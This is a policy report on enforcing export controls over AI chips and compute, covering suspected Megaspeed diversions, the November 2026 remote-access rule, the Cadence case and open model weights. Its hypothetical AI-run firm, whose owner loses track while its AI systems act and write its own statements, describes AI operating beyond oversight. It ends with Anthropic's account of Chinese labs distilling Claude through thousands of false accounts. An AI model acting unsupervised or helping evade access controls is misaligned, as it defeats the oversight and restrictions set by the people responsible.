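Bloomberg compared the number of chips imported with the number on site. Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centers, according to inventory details Nvidia shared with US officials. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouse stock made up the difference. In mid-December 2025, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the products sent to Megaspeed. Epoch AI, a research institute, takes Bloomberg's reporting to imply that the Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed imported.

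The unaccounted-for chips could all be in warehouses. That would be strange for a rental business, though, because stored chips earn nothing and lose value whenever Nvidia releases a better model. An inspector could settle this by matching serial numbers from the sales records against the machines installed and in storage. If Nvidia or BIS has done this for the whole fleet, neither has published the result.

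Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected or reviewed it over the previous six months and found no illicit transfers. The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had made these checks and which buildings they covered, but had received no reply by publication. The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that nobody had given his ministry evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that passed through its port on the way to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

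In late November 2026, Bloomberg traced an AI server rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan with the rack as security, and the lender's filings with Chinese regulators included its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made the rack, and that the model name matched a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought it. Three days after the story appeared, Gigabyte announced that it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

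The links to Megaspeed are suggestive. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a picture of the same Shanghai site when describing its largest data center to investors. But Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there. According to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*, Gigabyte said its customer was not among the seven blacklisted companies. If so, the rack reached China through a buyer the US government had not listed.

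Another company at the Shanghai site, Shanghai Kezhan, is partly owned by 7Road. In May 2025 it received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. The customs document falsely describes them as "storage chassis", the housing for a storage server. The product code was the one for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a metal housing and close to the roughly $227,000 per server in the Thai order.

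Such finds depend on luck. The rack came to light because its owner needed a loan, and Bloomberg notes that filings of this kind cover only hardware pledged as security. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. He conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling." The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation.

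### Who used the chips that stayed

Internal Megaspeed documents might have identified the users. According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, they describe $13.3 billion in deals and include equipment orders, customer deposits, loans and data-center agreements. Some of the largest entries name Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement under which Megaspeed would supply computing power and keep the hardware.

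Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, roughly 15 times the price of the servers in the Thai order. That suggests the systems are complete racks like the one in Shanghai. At 72 chips each, the 440 systems would contain almost 32,000 chips.

The documents identify a customer and show roughly how much it ordered, but they do not show who used the computing power or whether Chinese firms used it remotely. Apex's parent, Alibaba, runs a cloud business, so Apex could have been renting the chips for Alibaba's engineers or for thousands of other companies. The Commerce Department blacklisted Apex together with Megaspeed. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

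Evidence about users would have to come from login accounts, network traffic and the software running on the machines. Megaspeed and its customers would hold most of it. An inspector who walks through the building can count racks and see that they are running, but cannot see whether they are training a Chinese company's language model or processing images for a Malaysian hospital.

Suppose the drifting logistics firm imagined earlier had rented 500 of the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported, or less than 0.4 percent. Speedmatrix's customs entries, the land deal and the number of boxes at Sedenak would have been the same without this customer. Megaspeed's accounts would show the rental, but a cloud company has little reason to question a customer who pays on time.

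### What Malaysia's government knew

The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on December 1, 2026, that the government did "not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of the importers so that customs officials could record them and check whether the equipment later left the country.

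This admission is surprising because journalists had been using Malaysian import records that named Speedmatrix for more than a year. It also came long after the first warning in March 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Washington was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that the trade minister at the time had formed a task force to tighten the rules.

The permit system that followed in July 2025 may explain part of the problem. It covers the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US chips, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*, so it records a chip leaving Malaysia if the owner applies for a permit. A company importing servers for use in Malaysia fills in an ordinary customs form, with a code that it may share with laptop importers. Journalists who already suspected Speedmatrix could search for its name,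 but an official looking for every importer of AI chips has to read the descriptions on a huge number of forms and hope they are accurate. Johari may also have had a political reason to stress his government's ignorance, since doing so puts the burden on Washington and Nvidia.

In November he had said that investigators would check shipping manifests to see whether anyone had re-exported chips, but that he had not yet seen documents showing that data-center tenants had done so. He also wanted Nvidia to hand over its know-your-customer records, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports 117 approved data-center projects.

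A complete list of importers would have helped Malaysia follow the hardware. For Megaspeed, it would have included Speedmatrix, whose name customs already had, but not Apex or the companies behind it. The United States is now trying to get those names from data centers. A rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas operators to identify their end users if they serve companies in China and certain other countries.

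## Renting computing power, and the US rule of November 2026

A company that needs AI chips for a month would usually rent them from a cloud provider. It can open an account, choose the type and number of chips, give card or bank details, and start work as soon as machines are free. A customer that wants thousands of chips usually signs a contract reserving them for months or years.

What a provider rents out affects how much it knows about the users. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets servers and installs its own software. A platform service also runs the training software, so the customer mostly supplies data and settings. In colocation, the tenant brings its own servers and rents floor space, power and cooling. The building's owner may know the tenant well but know nothing about the companies that rent chips from the tenant.

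### What the provider can see

A cloud provider collects some facts simply to run the service and send the bill.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, contact details, times and network addresses of logins | Who controls the company that signed up |
| Payer | The card, bank account or reseller that settles the bill | Where the money came from before that |
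| Chips | Type, number and wiring | Which program they run |
| Hours | When each machine started and stopped | Whether any human wanted the work done |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and the addresses at the other end | The content, if the customer encrypts it |

The number of chips and the hours together put an upper limit on the amount of computing. If *N* chips with a peak speed of *s* operations per second run for *T* seconds, the total *C* must satisfy

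*C* ≤ *N* × *s* × *T*

An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real jobs often get less than half of the peak, but even 40 percent would be about three times as many operations as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Network traffic gives a rough idea of what kind of work a customer is running. Training a large model keeps the chips busy day and night and moves a great deal of data between them, while little goes in or out of the building. Answering users' requests produces a stream of small messages that usually rises and falls with the time of day. A customer could disguise training with fake traffic but would have to pay for the wasted capacity.

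Confidential computing hides the content of the work from the provider. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but most programs can only work on decrypted data, so the provider's administrators could in principle copy it from memory while a program runs. With confidential computing, the chip sets aside a protected area of memory and signs a report on its hardware and the software loaded in that area. The customer checks the report, then sends its decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected area. The chip encrypts any data that leaves the area.

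If the hardware works as designed, the provider cannot read the model, the training data or the questions that users send. The provider still knows the account, the payer, the number of chips, the hours and the volume of traffic, but it would have to ask the customer what the chips were for.

### Attempts to build a checkpoint

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reasoning, which was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions behind this position:

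- In 2009, BIS decided that when a customer uses rented computers to create technical data and then exports the data, the provider is not the exporter.
- In 2011, it added that a provider needs no export license for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it concluded that using software online without downloading it does not count as an export of the software.

BIS wrote these opinions for particular cases, not as a full set of rules for the cloud. But under the same reasoning, after the chip controls began in October 2022, a Chinese company barred from importing an advanced chip could generally rent one in the United States or a third country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that this would raise China's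 access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent, which implies a stock of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals.

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have borrowed know-your-customer checks from banking. Compute providers would identify customers whose use passed a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that it covered developers of the most capable models but not ordinary customers.

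In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a rule with some of these features, aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rented American servers. US providers of IaaS would have had to write and follow a customer identification program. They would also have had to confirm beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, 2024). According to a National Law Review summary, providers and their foreign resellers would have had to report known cases of foreign persons training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department would have been able to cut off certain foreign customers.

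The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but did not finish the rule that year. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI-reporting part, and no final version appears to have followed. The proposal would have covered data centers inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not. But it aimed to identify foreign customers, so an American-owned firm run by AI systems would have had to prove little more than that it was American.

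Congress tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House first passed in September 2024 but which stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, a committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it again on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The act would let BIS require licenses when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network. That could include a chip in Virginia, since US export jurisdiction covers everything in the country. BIS would still have to write rules on which items and customers need a license.

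IAPS finds the Senate's version too narrow because it covers only IaaS. A Chinese developer barred from renting bare servers could train the same model on a platform service, so IAPS wants the Senate to cover platforms too. The House text is much broader and might cover ordinary online software.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (July 2026) gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense legislation. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when the administration acted without it.

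### What the November rule requires

The new rule is 132 pages long and took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it but apparently did not write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

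The rule requires a company to get a license to export an advanced AI chip or server, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the company knows the item is going to a data center that gives too much computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

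"Too much" means more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of each operation)

The factor of 2 is there because each step combines a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps per second at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. BIS adds up the values for all the chips that the listed-country companies can use. The rule does not convert its threshold into numbers of chips, but an article in the National Law Review (2026) does:

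| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |

It takes 95 eight-chip servers to hold 758 H100s, and they draw about a megawatt before cooling. At the price in the Thai order described earlier, those servers would cost around $22 million. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import per year without a license. Because the threshold is fixed, it also becomes stricter with each faster generation of chips.

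#### How a sale works

Suppose a server maker wants to sell to a data center in Japan. The accounts by WilmerHale, the National Law Review and The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) suggest the following sequence:

1. The seller asks how the data center checks its own customers, and whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
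2. If the answers show that listed-country companies get, or will get, more than 12 million TPP, the seller needs a license. BIS reviews each application case by case.
3. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, the seller has a red flag. BIS then presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless it clears up the doubt before going ahead.
4. If the sale goes through without a license, the seller must notify the data center in writing that BIS has to authorize any later change to a restricted use. The seller must keep a record of this notice.
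5. If the data center later takes on enough listed-country business to pass the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even though no machine has moved.

Step 3 is the most useful part of the rule for finding hidden users. A seller could previously say that it did not know who rented the chips, but that answer now counts against it. "Knowledge" under the export regulations also includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an executive cannot avoid having knowledge by choosing not to read an email.

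These duties extend past the customer who signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, which covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains AI models for a listed-country company, takes part in training them, or supplies models to it. A data center might have to find out what a German software firm does for a client in Shanghai. The data center's billing records would not contain this information, and the German firm may not want to share it.

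#### Linked data centers

A provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one system. A network connection is enough to link them. So 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta would count as 800 if one provider ran them as a single pool.

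The rule seems less effective against a customer that splits its rentals between unrelated providers. If two companies each rented it 700 H100s, both would stay below the 12 million TPP threshold unless their systems were linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether a provider must add up the computing power of separate listed-country customers. Depending on the answer, two unrelated Chinese firms with 500 chips each might exceed the threshold together or both fall below it.

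#### Exemptions and existing customers

The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier has to give BIS the name of the listed-country company, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Katten points out that the exemption conflicts with a passage in the rule's preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

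The same rule created the license requirement for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries. US-headquartered buyers there are exempt, but the exporter must file a monthly report on what it sends them. Another National Law Review (2026) article lists the report's contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS receives these reports automatically, but it would have to ask for most records of who rents computing power.

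Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to listed-country companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. An application still pending on that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

Under BIS's current interpretation, some of those arrangements may have been illegal all along. Since October 2023, exporting advanced chips "for an entity" based in a listed country has required a license. BIS now says that this phrase always covered a company using more than half of a data center's computing power remotely, and it invites violators to report themselves. The interpretation matters for companies like Megaspeed, which served mostly Chinese clients. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule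 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

### A firm that rents 1,000 chips

In a hypothetical firm, AI systems make most operating decisions. The firm has a human owner, pays its bills and rents 1,000 H100s from a cloud provider. Together, the H100s provide 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold.

| The firm's parent | Location of the chips | Use | Does the rule restrict the rental? |
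|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ohio | Its own work | No |
| United States | Japan | Its own work | No, though the provider should check who owns the firm |
| China | Japan | Its own work | Yes |
| China | Ohio | Its own work | No, because nobody has exported the chips |
| Germany | Japan | Training a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| China | Japan | Product recommendations only | Probably not, once the supplier has reported it |

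The rule therefore restricts the rental only if the chips are outside the United States and the firm has a parent in a listed country or does AI work for a company with such a parent. If the Chinese-owned firm reduced its order to 700 chips, the order would fall below the threshold as long as the data center had no other listed-country customers whose chips would count toward the total.

None of these answers depends on who runs the firm. If the owner lived in Chicago and his AI systems did no work for companies from listed countries, the rental would be unrestricted even if he had completely lost track of the business.

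The rule could still leave useful records about such a firm. Katten advises data-center operators to get customers to state their plans in writing, including whether they will train models, and to write audit and suspension rights into their contracts. It also recommends keeping a running total of the computing power allocated to each group of related customers. An operator that followed this advice would notice if the firm went from 100 chips to 1,000, and could compare the increase with its stated plans, though the firm's AI systems might have written that statement. Under this rule, however, an operator in Ohio has no reason to keep any of these records.

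### Objections

The most serious legal objection is that Congress may never have given BIS this power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access.

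The government can reply that it is licensing hardware. Export rules have long made a sale depend on the buyer's intended use, and the new rule adds one more forbidden use. That argument seems good for chips that have not yet left the factory, but weaker for a server that has stood in Johor since 2024 and whose owner signs a contract with a new customer. BIS calls this a transfer, even though the server does not move and nobody else takes possession of it. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

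#### Cost and confidentiality

Law firms expect the rule to be expensive to follow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls it "onerous" because operators must measure TPP across all their customers, find out what some of those customers do for others, and renegotiate contracts that give them no right to ask. None of the firms gives a figure. They also sell help with these tasks, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulty. Counting chips should be cheap, because the provider already bills for them. Tracing a customer's owners and clients will probably cost much more, though few customers rent 758 H100s.

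Customers may also object to the loss of privacy. A data center's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and the data center now has to give information about it to its chip suppliers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that confidentiality agreements bind most operators there. He suggests a secure channel for reporting to the authorities, which would at least keep the details from other businesses.

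The checks cover who the customers are, who owns them and, in some cases, whom they work for. They don't require anyone to read a customer's data, so a provider of confidential computing could comply without weakening its encryption.

#### Customers who go elsewhere

Restrictions on one kind of supplier can send customers to another. For a Chinese company, the most obvious alternative is a data center in the United States, which the rule does not restrict. The chips and the provider would remain within reach of American courts, but the company would still get its computing power.

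It could also rent Chinese-made chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies worldwide that using certain advanced Chinese chips could itself break US export law, because the makers had probably relied on American technology without a license, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). A foreign data center that buys only Chinese hardware has much less to lose by ignoring the warning than one that needs Nvidia's products.

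Malaysia will be an early test of the rule, since data centers made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved between January and September 2026. Tan expects delays to some projects but thinks long-term demand will hold up. If he is right, most providers would rather check their customers than give up American chips.

#### Tenants that the landlord cannot see

Colocation is the hardest case in practice. The operator supplies the building and power, and a tenant installs the servers and may rent them to a reseller with its own customers. Operators do not run the machines, so they have no login records, and Tan says they "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users".

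One reply is that the tenant that owns the servers does have those records. The rule applies to whoever possesses the hardware, so the tenant has to keep track of its customers, and a chip supplier can demand the information before selling the tenant more chips. But the supplier has little leverage over a tenant that already has all the chips it wants, and the landlord would have difficulty noticing if that tenant lied about a customer.

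Data center landlords may also be liable. In *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, Robson (2025) warned a year before the rule that operators who merely host servers could break US export law if a tenant or subtenant was a forbidden user. He advised them to find out which chips are in the building, who owns them, who has access to them and why. Operators could require answers in future leases, but existing tenants may have no duty to give them.

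Malaysia's government plans to make data centers disclose how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they import. After the US rule took effect, Johari, the trade minister, said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. It was still collecting the information and had asked Washington to explain what the rule required.

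## Software delivered by download

A company that buys a design program usually gets a download link and a license key, so customs officers don't see the purchase. But export law has covered such sales for decades, along with drawings sent by email and advice given over the phone.

Officials call such downloads intangible transfers. *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, a study by Héau and Brockmann (2024) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how the control lists for missiles treat them. The lists cover software and "technology", which can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Emailing a controlled drawing abroad is an intangible transfer, while taking it there on a USB stick is a tangible one. Either may need a license, and so may uploading the drawing to a cloud server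 in one country and downloading it in another, even if both people work for the same company.

The United States also regulates "deemed exports". If an American firm shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, even though nothing has left the building, unless the person is a permanent US resident. British controls have covered transfers of technology by any means since 2004, but according to the UK guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, they generally depend on where the technology is going, not on anyone's nationality. EU countries differ on deemed exports, and DIGITALEUROPE's industry paper *Export Controls Tech Transfers* (2021) calls the EU's definition of "export" ambiguous for intangible transfers.

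### Policing without a border

Officials cannot inspect an email in transit, so most of the work falls to the exporter. It must decide whether the item, the buyer or the intended use requires a license, apply for one if so, and keep records, generally for five years under both US and EU rules. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) describes how compliance can involve logging every email, upload and download that contains controlled material, and checking the nationalities of people who attend a presentation.

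Companies audit their own records, and officials can demand to see them. An exporter that finds a violation can report it voluntarily in the hope of a lower penalty. Authorities need digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and logs, to check for themselves. SIPRI warns that some licensing offices may lack this skill. Bromley and Maletta conclude that enforcement relies heavily on companies and researchers policing themselves.

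They also find that software and technical data have often been of little use to a weapons program without skilled help and physical goods, as with Libya's centrifuge drawings. Software that is ready to run requires less of both.

### Cadence and the Central South CAD Center

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software and specialized hardware that engineers use to design and test chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by selling to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is under the Central Military Commission. The Commerce Department had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because the university used American components in supercomputers that US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Any later sale to NUDT needed a license,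 and Cadence never got one.

Cadence's database listed the customer as Central South CAD Center (CSCC), at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* notes that this address does not exist, but that 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. Cadence had sold to CSCC since 2002, so the name was not invented to get around the 2015 listing. Checking customers' names against the Entity List would not have flagged CSCC, because BIS did not add it as an alias of NUDT until June 2022, almost two years after Cadence stopped selling to it.

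The BIS order breaks down 56 illegal transfers to CSCC between 2015 and 2020:

| What Cadence supplied | Transfers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware lent, with related software | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Chip design technology | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software sold | 17 | $2.6 million |

BIS counted 61 violations, of which 56 were for the exports, two for later dealings with another company, and three for downloads by other blacklisted firms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* gives 59 exports and does not explain the difference.

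Hardware made up about 70 percent of the value and separately sold software less than 6 percent, so the case was only partly about downloads.

#### What the staff knew

On the day NUDT was added to the Entity List, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to it would now need a license. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, a sales executive wrote to an NUDT professor that future projects could use the CSCC name or any other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) contains these admissions and describes how some employees in China hid CSCC's connection to NUDT from the compliance staff, which included only one export control officer until 2019.

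The sales executive had a strong financial motive. In 2020, commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the executive's pay. For three more senior managers the share was between 0.47 and 1.44 percent, so commissions are a weaker explanation for their conduct. They may have wanted to keep a large account.

Cadence's finance department came close to finding the problem because CSCC paid late. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that Cadence had never had financial information on the company and that "there is literally nothing about them in English." A colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Although the customer seemed not to exist, the people checking its credit mainly wanted to know whether it would pay, and a finance vice president suggested relying on its payment history. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

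#### What exposed the buyer

In 2020 BIS tightened its rules on sales to military users, which led Cadence's compliance staff to review the company's Chinese customers. They found no public record of CSCC, but the company's own files listed contacts with NUDT email addresses and showed that Cadence hardware was on the university's campus. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC that September.

Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. It was satisfied because Phytium was a legally separate company with verifiable addresses and had signed a promise that its products would not support military items. But the head of CSCC had just told a Cadence executive that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium. When Cadence staff later had to send each company an audit letter, they attached both letters to a single email to the same NUDT professor.

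BIS subpoenaed Cadence's records in February 2021, months after Cadence's own review. The company had not voluntarily disclosed that review to the Justice Department, and the published documents do not include a reason for the subpoena. Cadence froze its dealings with Phytium on March 31, eight days before Phytium's listing took effect. Prosecutors sent a grand jury subpoena in November 2023 and reached a plea agreement with Cadence in July 2025, almost five years after the last sale to CSCC.

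The criminal penalties came to $117.8 million, made up of a $72.5 million fine and the forfeiture of $45.3 million, the full value of the transfers. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was $140.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). That is about three times the value of the transfers. Cadence got no credit for voluntary disclosure and only partial credit for cooperation. It must also complete two audits of its export compliance and send the results to BIS.

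### Seller's records in place of customs

The evidence against Cadence consisted largely of ordinary business records. Many of them would also exist if a customer bought only software.

| Record | What it showed | Would a download-only sale create it? |
|---|---|---|
| License keys | Staff emailed them to NUDT addresses | Yes |
| Download accounts | Some users had registered with Phytium email addresses | Yes |
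| Support records | The contacts for CSCC included NUDT researchers | If the customer asks for help |
| Quotes and contracts | A professor at NUDT received prices for $3.7 million of tools, and a 2017 order agreement named NUDT as a party | Usually |
| Installation records | Hardware went to the campus, not to the address on the purchase orders | No |
| Training invitations | Letters for CSCC staff stated that NUDT would pay their expenses | If the customer sends people |

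These records name individuals and cover years of contact, but BIS could read them only by asking for them or issuing a subpoena, as with a cloud company's billing records.

The license keys and download accounts were revealing partly because the buyer was careless. NUDT's researchers used their university email addresses while ordering in another organization's name. If they had registered a website for CSCC and used matching addresses, both would have looked normal. Cadence would still have known about the campus, because its technicians went there to install equipment. One of them described a "military based campus", and another explained that the site had no email or internet access. A buyer of software alone could have avoided those visits.

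#### Keys as a chokepoint

The license key is the closest equivalent to a border check for downloaded software. Anyone with an account may be able to download a large program, but it will not run until the seller issues a key, usually tied to a particular machine and an expiry date. The seller can therefore refuse a customer who has already downloaded the file.

Gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download software after the US government had blacklisted them. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the downloads as illegal exports, but for most of them the companies never received the keys needed to run the software. A stolen or cracked key would defeat this protection. Once a valid key is installed on a computer with no internet connection, the seller may learn nothing more until the customer asks for support or a renewal.

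The key and the contract would at least record what an AI-run organization bought. If the logistics firm from the earlier example ordered chip design software, the seller would know the firm's name, the number of licenses and perhaps the project. A salesperson might find the order odd, but the firm would be using its real name and would not be on any blacklist, and the salesperson would probably earn a commission. The Cadence case gives little reason to expect the seller to report the order to anyone outside the company.

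Most software would not get even this much scrutiny. Export controls generally exempt software in the public domain and programs that anyone can buy at retail without restrictions, according to Brockmann's 2026 SIPRI paper on AI exports. An AI-run firm's accounting package or web tools would normally need no export license, so the record of the purchase would go no further than the seller's invoice.

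### Software and models that nobody sells

Open-source software is free for anyone to download, inspect and change. Many developers also publish the weights of their AI models. An organization can get these files without buying them, so there is no invoice, credit check or license key, and it does not have to give the developer its name.

The website that hosts the file may log the time and network address of each download. Some developers require users to register and accept conditions before downloading. These records are less detailed than Cadence's and cover only copies downloaded from that site. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, and a company can download it once and run it on 100 machines.

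Large models are not especially hard to move, either. The size of the file is roughly

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. An office connection of one gigabit per second can download that in about 19 minutes. To a network provider, the traffic would look much like a large backup.

Running the model still takes hardware, but watching the chips is a poor way to detect an organization that only wants to use a model, not train one. Even a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fits in the memory of two eight-chip H100 servers. At the price in the Thai order, the two servers would cost about $450,000, and their 16 chips are about 2 percent of the number that would trigger the November 2026 rule. A much larger user would need more chips to handle many requests at once, but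 a firm using the model only for its own affairs might not.

Export law offers little help here. Brockmann notes that many AI models are open source, and that controlling every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Catch-all rules can cover unlisted software destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But someone has to know the intended use to apply them, and a developer who posts a file publicly may never have contact with the people who download it. Restricting publication would revive an old dispute over encryption. Bromley and Maletta recount how programmers argued that export controls on encryption violated free speech and made computers less secure.

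Developers therefore cannot reliably keep a model from a particular user once they have published it. After that, an outsider watching purchases might notice only an indirect sign of its use. If the logistics firm replaced a paid AI service with a downloaded model on servers it already owned, its supplier would see a canceled subscription, which could equally mean that the firm had stopped using AI.

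However, developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models on their own servers instead of publishing them, so customers need an account to use these models.

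## Access to AI models through false accounts

Anthropic, a US company, sells access to its Claude models through such accounts, but not to customers in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In 2026 it accused several Chinese AI laboratories of using Claude through tens of thousands of accounts in other names and training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals secretly distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

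This case has the most detailed public account of any covert purchase in which the buyer received only text. Almost all of that account comes from the seller.

### Three sets of figures

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that it had counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time.

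The next accusation was against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

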